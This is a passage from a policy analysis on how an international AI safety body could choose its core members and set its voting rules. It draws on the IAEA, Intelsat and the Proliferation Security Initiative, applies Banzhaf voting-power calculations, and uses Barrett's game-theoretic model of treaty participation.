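The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials, has no formal rule for choosing its core group. A state joins the initiative by endorsing the Statement of Interdiction Principles, a short text in which participants promise to act against such shipments as far as their own law and international law allow. More than 100 states have done so. The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or formal vote.

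A smaller Operational Experts Group of 21 states plans exercises and works out the practical details. Its members include the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, Argentina and Russia, which joined in 2004. The Statement of Interdiction Principles contains no rules for choosing this group. The founders brought in states with useful navies, customs services, ports or intelligence, and others joined later. South Korea endorsed the principles in 2009 and joined the group a year later.

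This resembles a contribution test without the legal wording. It is quick, and a state that does little has little reason to want a place. But an excluded state has no rule to appeal to, and the group has no procedure for removing a member that has become unhelpful. The larger problem is that a core of volunteers leaves out unwilling states, even when their cooperation is important. China has never endorsed the principles, although its ports and companies matter greatly to the trade the initiative is meant to stop.

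### The proposal for the institutes' network

The AI institutes' network also began as a group of volunteers. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed a more definite structure shortly before its first meeting in San Francisco. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, and divided participants into three tiers:

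- Core members are countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent body. They vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shares. In return they help to run it and keep their own cybersecurity strong.
- Associate members are countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning. They join working groups and see some shared material, but have no vote.
- Observers can be other governments, international organisations, universities or companies. They contribute expertise to particular projects.

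The plan also has permanent and rotating places, but these are in a small secretariat and carry no extra votes. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States at the time, would staff the secretariat permanently, and one to three other core members would join them in rotation. Adan and colleagues wanted the secretariat to organise cooperation without becoming a centre of power, and expected more of its places to rotate as other institutes matured.

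The plan applies a capability test twice, once for a vote and once for a permanent place in the secretariat. It has no procedure for demoting a member whose institute declines or changes purpose. Such a procedure would have mattered seven months later, when the American institute's mission changed. A permanent place should therefore depend on what an institute does now, and someone other than its own government should check this. The network has since made the British institute its coordinator, which brings it closer to an alternative the plan mentions, in which a single institute does the secretariat's work.

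### Capability tests for AI

The test for joining the core group of an AI safety body could be whether a state hosts frontier developers, controls computing power or runs a competent evaluation institute. Each criterion would produce a different core group.

| Test | Clearly admits | Depends on the definition | Leaves out, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting frontier developers | United States, China | Britain, France, United Arab Emirates | Japan, Singapore, Kenya |
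| Controlling computing power | United States, China | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan (chip supply); United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia (data centres) | Kenya, most of Latin America |
| Running a competent evaluation institute | Britain, United States | Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, the EU, China | The Netherlands, United Arab Emirates |

The hosting test selects governments that can order a developer to stop, the power that matters most in an emergency. Read strictly, it admits only two states, which would hardly need a core group. If it is read more loosely, the founders have to specify how far behind the leaders a developer may be. Adan and colleagues described both China and the United Arab Emirates as close to the frontier in 2024. Britain is hard to classify because Google DeepMind does much of its research in London but belongs to an American company.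 Developers do not show outsiders their most advanced internal models, so Egypt's demand for proof would be harder to meet in AI than it was in nuclear power.

Computing power is easier to observe, since large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. But "control" of it can mean several things. Suppose an American company builds a data centre in the Emirates with chips that a Taiwanese factory made on Dutch machines. The Emirates could cut off the centre's electricity, the United States could refuse an export licence, and Taiwan or the Netherlands could delay future supplies. A test based on location would admit the Emirates to the core group, one based on ownership would admit the United States, and only one based on the supply chain would admit Taiwan and the Netherlands. Taiwan would also need the special membership clause discussed earlier.

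The evaluation test is the only one that a middle-sized country can decide to pass. A government can build a good institute in a few years for far less than the cost of a frontier developer, much as China built an Antarctic station. Countries pass this test by working on safety, whereas they pass the hosting and computing tests by having the capabilities that may create the danger. However, the evaluation test has obvious gaps. Australia and Kenya joined the network in 2024 without a dedicated institute, so the founders evidently did not apply the test strictly. China had no official national institute when the IAPS proposal appeared, and the association that Chinese organisations presented as a counterpart in February 2025 is a coalition of existing bodies. A competent institute may also lack access to the models that matter. Adan and colleagues suggest that companies share information with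 the American and British governments largely because the companies are located in those countries and feel pressure from their governments.

For a body that mainly develops tests, an evaluation requirement is probably enough. A body meant to limit what developers do also needs the governments of the countries where developers are based, even if their institutes are weak. The obvious way to combine the two approaches is to name those governments as core members and admit others only if they meet the evaluation requirement.

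The IAEA's method of adding the most advanced state in each missing region would broaden such a core. In AI it might bring in Brazil for Latin America and Russia for Eastern Europe. The choice for the Middle East and South Asia would be harder, because India, with its large pool of engineers, and the United Arab Emirates, with its data centres, would both have a case. Israel also has strong AI research, but it belongs to no IAEA region. In the 1990s the Arab states made their support for Board reform conditional on keeping Israel out of the Middle East group until a comprehensive peace. A new AI body that copied the IAEA's regions would face the same dispute.

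### Seating the United States and China from the start

The IAEA is the best precedent for including rival powers in the core group from the start. The United States sent its draft Statute to the Soviet Union in July 1955, before circulating it to 84 other states. Both governments sat in the twelve-nation group that revised the draft and on the agency's first Board. Each could accept inspections by an agency its rival helped direct because it helped direct the agency too. Similarly, if one frontier AI state and its friends wrote the rules, the other would have a reason to treat the body as hostile. If it rejected the rules, they could not slow its developers.

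The Soviet experience also gives less reason to fear that a rival inside the core will paralyse it. In 1961 Moscow wanted to divide the Board equally between socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. In 1970 it backed a smaller Board than the Western states wanted, but the plenary adopted the larger one by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. The Soviet Union stayed after losing both arguments. It could lose them because it had no veto over the Board's composition, so the risk of paralysis depends heavily on the voting rules.

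Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks may reveal how to carry out the attacks, and Adan and colleagues think methods for such tests may have to stay among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. They suggest making China an associate, or admitting particular Chinese researchers and institutions as observers. That might have worked as a first step in 2024, but China has since founded its own organisation and has little reason to accept a non-voting place in someone else's. A core group could instead seat both states and leave the most sensitive testing to smaller groups.

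Founders also give up leverage if they grant a seat before a state has accepted any duties. Downs and colleagues likewise advise starting with the most committed states, and the IAEA's history suggests that a major power can be added later. China joined the agency only in 1984. According to Mayhew, the Board recommended a Statute amendment to accommodate it "unanimously and even without any discussion", in the same year that a dispute over a few extra seats for Africa and the Middle East and South Asia entered its eighth year. A latecomer does lose the chance to write the rules. In 1984 China could accept an agency that others had designed because the agency's inspections mainly concerned states without nuclear weapons. But an AI body would ask China to accept limits on its own leading companies.

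The case for including both countries from the start is therefore stronger for a body with real powers over developers. The founders do not need to name either one. They could reserve seats for countries that host frontier developers, which today would include both, and hold each seat open until that country's government accepts the same reporting duties as the other members. If either stayed away, the rest could begin work without repeating the League's mistake of guaranteeing a place to a state that had not yet agreed to join.

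### Entrenchment, rotation and review

States that found a body will tend to write criteria for its core group that they themselves meet, and then stay in the group to apply them. India warned in 1956 that the industrial countries would dominate the IAEA's Board and reproduce a colonial relationship. In 2015 Iran was still complaining of the Board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". The Board has grown more slowly than the agency's membership, which partly supports the complaint. In 1957 it had 23 seats for about 60 members, or 38 per cent. allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026), a report on Angola's election to the Board, gives the agency's membership as 182 in September 2026, so the Board's 35 seats now cover only 19 per cent.

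At the IAEA, rotation applies mostly to the states that were weaker to begin with, which is a problem for the usual reply that seats can rotate and members can review the arrangement later. Designated members can return every year, but states in regional seats must take a break between terms. Pakistan calculated in 1977 that states in Africa and in the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average between turns, compared with less than six elsewhere. Under the IAPS proposal, too, only the less developed institutes would take turns in the secretariat.

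Formal reviews have changed core groups even less. The UN Charter put a review conference on the General Assembly's agenda for 1955, but none has taken place. The Antarctic Treaty has allowed any Consultative Party to call one since 1991, but no party has. IAEA members agreed on a reform in 1999, after 22 years of talks, but it has not taken effect. It would enlarge the Board to 43 seats, though only three of the eight new seats would be elected and the other five would be designated. Two-thirds of all members must accept the reform, which meant 120 states in 2025, and only 68 had done so. At fewer than two acceptances a year, the remaining 52 would take more than 25 years even if no new state joined. The plenary must also approve, by a 90 per cent vote, a list that assigns every member to a region. Mayhew found that some governments considered even the existence of a draft list too sensitive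 to discuss.

In all these cases the old arrangement continues if members fail to agree, so the states that benefit from it only have to wait. An AI body could reverse this by making designated seats expire after, say, five years unless two-thirds of the plenary renewed them, with an outside panel reporting on which states still met the test. A shorter term might suit AI better because the field changes quickly. Getting the frontier states to agree would be difficult. Belgium argued in 1956 that the countries supplying the IAEA's uranium were entitled to seats because the agency could not exist without them. The United States and China could make much the same argument about AI, and either might refuse to join a core group from which a hundred other governments could remove it.

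## What the core group decides and how it votes

A core seat is worth more to a state if the group makes important decisions and the state can block the ones it dislikes. The United States and China might willingly join seven other governments to plan research projects, but they would examine the voting rules much more closely if the same group could order their developers to stop training a model.

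### Dividing powers between the core and the plenary

The core group is better suited to powers that need speed or secrecy, while powers that affect every member need broad consent. The last column below gives one workable way to divide these powers, though no existing AI body uses it in full.

| Power | What it mainly needs | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Work programme | Speed, because the field changes within months | The core group, within priorities that the plenary sets |
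| Budget | Broad consent from those who pay | The core group drafts, the plenary approves |
| Appointing the head | Trust from states outside the core | The core group nominates, the plenary confirms |
| Access to sensitive test results | Secrecy | A small cleared group sees the details, all members get the conclusions |
| Setting standards | Speed at first, then broad consent | The core group adopts temporary standards, the plenary confirms them |
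| Admitting members | Broad consent | The plenary, after the core group has checked the conditions |
| Amending the founding text | The broadest consent | The plenary by a large majority, followed by ratification |

A plenary that meets once a year is too slow for some technical standards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a limit on training left unchanged for two years would allow far more capable models than intended. The paper's draft treaty lets the head of a technical body change a limit at once when delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the core group approves it. An open body could also have the plenary confirm or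 cancel the new limit at its next meeting.

Core members may claim to need more secrecy than they do. The details of a cyberattack test may have to stay within a small group, but most governments only need to know whether the model is dangerous and what to do about it. If the core group also controls whether they are told this, a frontier state could keep quiet about a failure by one of its own companies. Scher and colleagues allow the head of their technical body to release details to other members or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. But the core group appoints and can dismiss that person. The plenary should have a say in both decisions. At the IAEA, the Board appoints the Director General with the plenary's approval.

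Ordinary members have some influence if they pay part of the budget. In Scher and colleagues' draft, only core members pay, which is generous to poorer countries but leaves them no contributions to withhold. A core group could most easily protect its own position by controlling admission and amendment, so there is little reason to give it the final decision on either.

WAICO's agreement does not create a core group. It provides for only a Council and a Secretariat, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The Council takes the decisions, and its quorum is two-thirds of all member states, so it appears to be a plenary body. It elects a chairperson at its annual session, but the agreement does not specify the chairperson's powers. The Secretariat in Shanghai will probably run the organisation between sessions, unless the Council's rules of procedure set up a committee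 to do so.

### Consensus, majorities, weights and vetoes

Under consensus, a decision passes if no member objects. States risk little by joining, because other members cannot outvote them, and states usually comply with decisions they have accepted. However, a single government can hold out for a concession or weaken a proposal.

Majority voting is faster, but an outvoted minority may ignore the result or leave. This is a serious problem for an AI body, because states without frontier developers would form a large majority and could outvote the states that would have to carry out most of the decisions.

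WAICO combines the two rules. Magliveras reports that its Council must first exhaust every effort to reach consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. If the 29 states that signed the agreement on 16 July 2026 were the only members, 20 would make a quorum and 14 of those could pass a decision, or fewer if some abstained. A minority of the membership could therefore bind the organisation. On this account, China has one vote, like every other member, and no formal veto.

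Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, usually because they pay more, use more of a service or have larger economies. *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a proposal from the American think tank SCSP, would give votes to companies as well as states. States together would have twice as many votes as the companies. The states' votes would be divided according to how many qualifying AI companies each state hosts, with at least one vote per state. The founders would be the G20 countries and other states with large developers, such as the United Arab Emirates.

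The minimum could cancel out most of the weighting. Suppose there are twelve companies with one vote each, seven of them American, four Chinese and one Emirati. The states then share 24 votes. The 17 G20 countries without a qualifying company get one each, leaving seven for the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. The United States would get about four of the 24, or 17 per cent, although it hosts more than half of the companies. The formula also gives a government more votes when more of its companies cross the size threshold, which is an odd incentive for a body concerned with risk.

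A veto lets its holder stop a decision but not force one through. Consensus gives every member a veto, while the UN Security Council gives one only to its five permanent members. Whether vetoes make the world safer depends on what happens when no decision passes. A veto prevents a large model from being trained if developers need the core group's approval first, but it lets training continue if they may go ahead until the group tells them to stop.

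Negotiators sometimes give a powerful state special protection in the rules and still fail to persuade it to join. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, divides its council into chambers of states with similar interests, and a majority in any chamber can block important decisions. A 1994 agreement guaranteed the United States a seat in one of these chambers if it joined, but it still hasn't joined.

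### Counting voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The normalised Banzhaf index measures how often each member's vote is decisive, meaning that a decision would pass with the member's yes vote but fail if it switched to no. A member's index is the number of possible voting combinations in which its vote is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

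In a hypothetical core group of nine states, two permanent and seven elected, a decision needs six votes. Without vetoes, a member is decisive when exactly five of the other eight vote yes. This can happen in 56 ways, so each member has 56 of the 504 decisive cases across all nine members, or 11.1 per cent.

If the six votes must include both permanent members, a decision also needs at least four of the seven elected members. There are 35 + 21 + 7 + 1 = 64 ways to get four, five, six or seven of them. Each permanent member is decisive in all 64 cases, because the decision fails without it. An elected member is decisive only when both permanent members and exactly three of the other six elected members vote yes, which can happen in 20 ways. The members are decisive in (2 × 64) + (7 × 20) = 268 cases in total. Each permanent member holds 64/268, or 23.9 per cent, of the voting power, and each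 elected member holds 20/268, or 7.5 per cent.

| Rule | Combinations that pass | Decisive cases: permanent / elected | Index: permanent / elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine members, six votes, no vetoes | 130 of 512 | 56 / 56 | 11.1% / 11.1% |
| Nine members, six votes including both permanent members | 64 of 512 | 64 / 20 | 23.9% / 7.5% |
| One permanent member leaves, but the rule still requires its vote | 0 of 256 | 0 / 0 | Undefined |
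| One permanent member leaves, and only the other keeps a veto | 29 of 256 | 29 / 15 | 21.6% / 11.2% |

The veto raises the number of cases in which a permanent member's vote is decisive only from 56 to 64, but cuts the number for an elected member from 56 to 20. Its main effect is therefore to reduce the elected members' influence. It also halves the number of combinations of members that can pass a decision. Any four elected members can still block a decision by voting against it.

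If one permanent member leaves and the rule still requires its vote, nothing can pass. The eight remaining states could not adopt a budget or appoint a new head, even if they all agreed. If the same rule governs amendments, they could not repeal it either.

Founders can avoid this by limiting the requirement to permanent members that still belong to the body. They should also adjust the threshold, because six votes are harder to get from eight members than from nine. With a threshold of six and one remaining veto, about 11 per cent of combinations pass. Lowering the threshold to five raises this to 25 per cent, close to the figure for the original group without vetoes. But it also raises the remaining permanent member's index to 31 per cent, so one state's departure would leave its rival with more power than before.

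The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but allies tend to vote together, and two rival permanent members might agree on very little. If the United States and China always voted in opposite ways, the version with two vetoes would never pass anything. The index also does not account for who writes the proposals. It is most useful for checking a voting rule before anyone knows what the disputes will be.

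### Intelsat: votes tied to investment and use

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, gave the United States a built-in advantage but did not let it decide every important question alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built a satellite network by itself in the early 1960s. It chose a shared system largely to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T.

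The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964. Members invested capital, paid for the service and received a return on their investment. Their votes depended on their expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls also counted, which increased the American share because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam. COMSAT, a private company the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the satellites.

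Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 per cent. New members could receive no more than 17 per cent of all votes, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room for them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. (These numbers do not quite fit together, since 83 per cent of 60.1 is 49.9. A starting share of 61 per cent would fit.)

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so some European votes were necessary. But for budgets, contracts, launches and a few other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after sixty days. The United States could then overrule a united Europe on those matters if the other three countries supported it. Members rarely tested these rules and took most decisions unanimously.

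In return for favourable terms, the United States had promised to negotiate a permanent settlement later. Talks began in 1969, members agreed on a text in May 1971, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share at 40 per cent regardless of use and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. They also created an Assembly of Parties, where each country had one vote, and a Board of Governors, which handled daily management and allocated seats according to investment shares.

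The Board could take an important decision with two-thirds of the weighted votes. With 40 per cent, the United States could have blocked that route alone, but a decision also passed if all but three governors supported it, whatever their weights. To block a decision, the United States therefore needed at least three other governors to withhold their support. A rule like this also lets a body keep making decisions if its largest member refuses to cooperate.

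Intelsat's members changed its core group within nine years, while the IAEA's members have tried for decades without success. Intelsat's interim agreements already included an obligation to renegotiate, and all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The United States therefore knew it was giving up later influence in exchange for a quick start and control of the early technical choices. An AI leader that expected its advantage to grow would have less reason to accept the same bargain.

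### Intelsat as a model for AI

A Forethought paper suggests considering Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks. The paper argues that weighted votes with high thresholds for major decisions can keep the United States in charge while giving its allies real influence. It also cites Intelsat's speed in going from an American law to an international agreement in two years and achieving global coverage five years later. The paper leaves open whether a joint AGI project is a good idea.

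The comparison has several weak points, some of which the paper acknowledges. AGI would matter much more militarily than communications satellites, and private companies lead its development. The United States also depends more on its allies than it did in 1964, particularly for Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. Forethought thinks this might make a deal fairer but slower to negotiate.

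Secrecy is a bigger difficulty. Intelsat's members had free access to all its inventions and technical data, but an AGI project might need to keep its inventions secret. A reader responding to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, which alone could make the project undesirable. Forethought proposes to address this by limiting full technical access to a small number of founders.

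Intelsat also succeeded without its main rival, the Soviet Union, which set up its own network, Intersputnik. That network remained small and did Intelsat little harm. A frontier AI state that stayed outside an AI safety body would be a more serious concern.

Under the proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the project's equity. Another 15 per cent would be split among eight other founders: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries in good standing, roughly those that do not train frontier models without permission, would receive 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, while companies would have no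 votes.

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with most of the votes, would decide them alone. Its Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, would be 100 per cent and every other member's would be zero, although the others could own up to 48 per cent of the project. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

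The founders' agreement matters because the United States could otherwise reach two-thirds of the votes alone. If companies bought the entire 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes, and if votes were counted only within that part, the American share would rise to 67.5 per cent. The draft treaty at the end of the note requires only two-thirds of the votes and leaves out the founders' separate agreement. A government negotiating on this basis would want that condition in the treaty itself.

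Some of the proposed safeguards do not depend on votes. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it succeeds. They might protect smaller founders better than a few per cent of the vote would, if the technology works and the United States cannot build a replacement quickly.

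Countries outside the founding group would have neither protection. The note argues that they would join because they might otherwise have no influence over AGI and little share in its benefits. China could buy equity, but the note presumes that the United States would refuse to let it be a founder. China seems to have little reason to accept a minority share in a project that its rival would control.

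### Scher and colleagues: a council of two

Scher and colleagues assume the opposite, that an agreement has to include both frontier states. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Any state could join, but the Executive Council governing the agreement would initially have only two members, the United States and China.

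The Council decides by consensus. It sets policy, adopts the budget, approves inspections of suspicious sites and appoints the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates monitoring. Either government can also veto any decision of the technical body. Because the Council has only two members, each has a Banzhaf index of 50 per cent and every other party has zero. The paper argues that this reflects where power over AI lies, and that having fewer participants makes it easier to change the rules quickly. The Council can add members later.

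The vetoes work well for training. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ may start only after American and Chinese inspectors have both approved them in writing. If the two governments disagree, the run cannot start. Neither government can relax the overall limits alone.

Inspections have the opposite default. Inspecting a suspicious site requires consensus in the Council, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Either could also block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Their draft relies instead on the two countries' intelligence services,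 which receive everything the technical body learns. This might reassure the United States and China, but other members would have to trust one or both of them.

Ordinary members would accept substantial obligations without having a vote. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, so the rules would affect universities and fairly small companies. A French developer, for instance, would have to show its training code and data to the technical body, which would share information about the run with both powers. Other states could recommend changes to the treaty, but the Council could amend it without their consent. They could attend a review conference every three years, and the Council could invite some of them to its discussions.

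The authors expect most governments to sign once they understand the danger, partly because the two leading powers would be asking them to. They also mention access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions as ways to persuade governments. A country with no frontier developers might reasonably agree, since it would give up little, pay nothing towards the regular budget, and gain protection if the halt worked. The case is weaker for Britain, France, Japan and the Emirates, which have companies and research to lose and would be unlikely to accept American and Chinese control over both.

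Some concessions would barely slow decisions. The Council could keep its power to adjust technical limits, while amendments to the treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of all members. Ordinary members could also have the right to start an inspection that only a large majority could stop. Frontier states would find the second change much harder to accept, because they could no longer protect themselves from scrutiny. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an agreement like theirs does not yet exist.

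### MAGIC: a wide moratorium and a narrow laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would allow advanced research to continue at only one institution in the world, MAGIC itself. They suggest the same threshold of 10²⁴ operations. Member states would prohibit all other training runs above it and require cloud-computing providers to enforce the ban. MAGIC would work in a highly secure facility, or perhaps a network of fewer than ten laboratories, and would make its models more powerful only after showing that the previous ones were safe.

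Under the proposal, as many states as possible would join the moratorium, because any country outside it could host the prohibited training. Far fewer people would take part in the most advanced research. MAGIC would select researchers for expertise and security while trying to represent different countries, and it would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. It can give members a better reason for this secrecy than most core groups can, because a technique that makes small models safer might also make large ones more capable.

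Hausenloy and colleagues give ordinary states three reasons to join: greater safety, a share of the economic and scientific benefits, and influence over a technology that a few companies now control. Safety is the most convincing reason for a state with no frontier developer, which would give up nothing it currently does. However, its safety would depend on MAGIC being as careful as it claimed, and the state would have no access to the research that could show whether it was.

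The promise of influence is not supported by any voting rules. The paper does not specify who would appoint MAGIC's director, who would decide that a model was safe enough to expand, or how members would divide the proceeds. It suggests that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion the project, so they might well end up controlling it. The paper sets aside the political feasibility of a moratorium, but how MAGIC would be run is part of what an ordinary government would be agreeing to when it joined.

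Members could leave the research to a small group and still control the major decisions. The rules could require a plenary vote before MAGIC moved from narrow scientific tools to general-purpose systems, and before it released any system for commercial use. Neither decision would need to be quick, since MAGIC's monopoly is meant to remove the pressure to hurry. Inspectors from outside the core states could have full access and report to the plenary without revealing technical details.

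## Why states join or stay out: a worked model

A government with no seat in the core group might join a safety body because it wants AI to become less dangerous. But it could stay out and free-ride on the others, a problem that economists have long analysed in environmental treaties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which agreements can last without a third party to enforce them, and reached pessimistic conclusions for problems that many countries share. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, put the argument in a linear form that needs only simple arithmetic.

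### Why only four of twenty states join

Each of N identical states can take a safety measure, such as making its developers submit to outside testing. The measure costs that state c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of b. Because b is less than c, no state would act alone. When k states act, each of them gets bk − c and each of the others gets bk.

States first decide whether to join. The members then decide together whether to take the measure, and they do so only if bk − c is at least zero, because otherwise they would be better off doing nothing. The model assumes that members keep their promises. An agreement is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Both conditions hold when the number of members is the smallest whole number at or above c/b. (Barrett requires a number strictly above c/b, which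 makes a difference only when c/b is itself a whole number.)

With N = 20, b = 2 and c = 7, c/b is 3.5, so four states join.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (acting would give −1, so they do not act) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 20 | 33 | – | 38 |

The fourth member stays because the other three would stop acting if it left, and it would get 0 instead of 1. A fifth member would leave because the other four would keep acting, and it would get 8 instead of 3. The twenty states gain 132 in total from the four-member agreement, 20% of the 660 they would gain if everyone took part.

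Large agreements are stable in this model only when they achieve little. If the measure cost 39 instead of 7, all twenty states would join, but each would gain only 1. When cooperation is very valuable, it is worthwhile even if only a few states take part, so the rest can leave it to them.

The model determines how many states join but not which ones. Barrett notes that if states choose one after another, the early ones all stay out and the last ones join. In the example, sixteen governments could refuse in turn, knowing that the final four would still find an agreement worthwhile. A government therefore has a reason to rule out membership early and publicly, if others will believe it.

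The example helps explain why a government might stay out of an AI body that it hopes will succeed, but its figure of four members is not a forecast. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) gives the standard result as typically two or three members when there are no additional incentives. Real environmental agreements are much larger, with an average of 25 countries according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Some may be large because they require little of their members, as the model would predict. But Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, showed that the small number depends on assumptions about costs, and that under other assumptions a stable agreement can be arbitrarily large.

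### Adding a benefit for members only

A club benefit, p, can change the decision by raising a member's payoff to bk − c + p. When all the others belong, a state that leaves saves the cost of 7 but loses the benefit of 2 from its own measure, so it gains c − b = 5 before counting the loss of p. Full membership is therefore stable once p reaches 5. At exactly 5, a state gets 38 whether it stays or leaves, and above 5 it prefers to stay.

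A slightly smaller benefit may add no members. If states receive p simply for belonging, there are still only four members when p is 4.9. If they receive it only while they take the measure, a benefit of 4 shrinks the agreement from four members to two. Two states can then each gain by acting without the others (4 − 7 + 4 = 1), so they no longer need a third and fourth member, and the other two drop out.

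The benefit must be worth more to the recipient than it costs the other members to provide, and members must be able to withhold it from outsiders. Members cannot create it just by paying each other, because a state that receives 5 and pays 5 in dues has no more reason to stay than before. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, mention trade agreements with tariffs on outsiders and research partnerships that share their results only with members. Outsiders become worse off as such groups grow, so most models predict that everyone will join. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes something similar for AI, in which democracies would make access to their markets conditional on verifiable safety standards.

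A benefit like market access also grows with membership. If access to each other member's market is worth 0.5 to a member, the eleventh state to join gains access worth 5, which just covers its net cost, and every state after that gains by joining. With fewer than ten members, the benefit is too small to attract another state, so the body can remain stuck with a handful of members even though all twenty states would be content to stay if they had all joined.

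### Minimum participation clauses

A minimum participation clause delays everyone's obligations until enough states have joined. If the treaty in the example required all twenty states, any one of them could stop it by refusing to join. Each state would get 33 by joining and nothing by refusing. In theory, this solves the free-riding problem without any club benefit.

However, if one state refused to join, the other nineteen might amend the treaty and act without it, which would give each of them 31 instead of 0. A government that expects this will refuse, because it would then get 38. A lower threshold has the same weakness. If the treaty required twelve states and only eleven joined, those eleven could still get 15 each by going ahead. The threat not to act is believable only with a threshold of four, because three states would lose by acting, but four would have joined even without the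 clause.

Repeated dealings do not raise this limit above four states. Barrett considers an agreement whose members punish a defector by suspending their own measures until it has made amends by acting alone. With four members, the three that punish get 2 each during the suspension and would get 1 by forgiving the defector at once, so they carry out the punishment. With five members, those that punish would get 2 each and would get 3 by forgiving, so they would forgive and the threat would fail.

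Most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require, and Barrett suggests that the clauses mainly help states coordinate. In the market example, a clause set at eleven members would let governments sign without the risk of getting stuck in a small group, and once eleven had joined, none would gain by leaving.

Harstad models a climate treaty that limits emissions but not investment in green technology. If a country stays out, the others threaten to sign only a short agreement and wait for it to return. They might really carry out this threat, because they don't want to lock in a long agreement without that country. Countries invest little under a short agreement, since those with the most green technology will have to make the largest cuts in the next round. The low investment also hurts the absent country, which gives it a reason to take part, so very large coalitions can be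 stable.

Members of an AI body could copy the timing, for instance by adopting limits for one year instead of ten when a frontier state refuses to join. The threat would work only if the absent government lost something from the delay and the members expected it to join later. The members would also have to spend that year under a weak agreement while models improved.

### Two frontier states and eighteen others

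In Barrett's model, all states are identical, so it doesn't matter which four join. For AI, the most important departure from the model is that the United States and China can reduce the danger far more than the others can. In an unequal version of the example, each of them can restrain its developers, which gives every state a benefit of 15 but costs the state that acts 20. The other eighteen states have no frontier developers to restrain, so they bear no cost. Neither frontier state would act alone, but if both act, each nets 10. The pair is stable because if either left, the other would stop too. The other eighteen get 30 each whether they join or not.

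The number of members is therefore a very poor measure of how much such a body achieves. How many states a treaty would burden depends partly on where it sets its limits. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposed thresholds for regulating models that ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. A limit near the top of that range would affect mainly the frontier states, while one near the bottom would also burden many countries that could otherwise join without giving anything up.

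Differences between states can also make cooperation easier. Finus and McGinty (2015) reached this conclusion by modelling agreements among states with different costs and benefits, with and without payments between them. States that gain a lot from restraint but cannot supply it could pay the states that can. In the example, the eighteen other states would together gain 540 if the two frontier states agreed.

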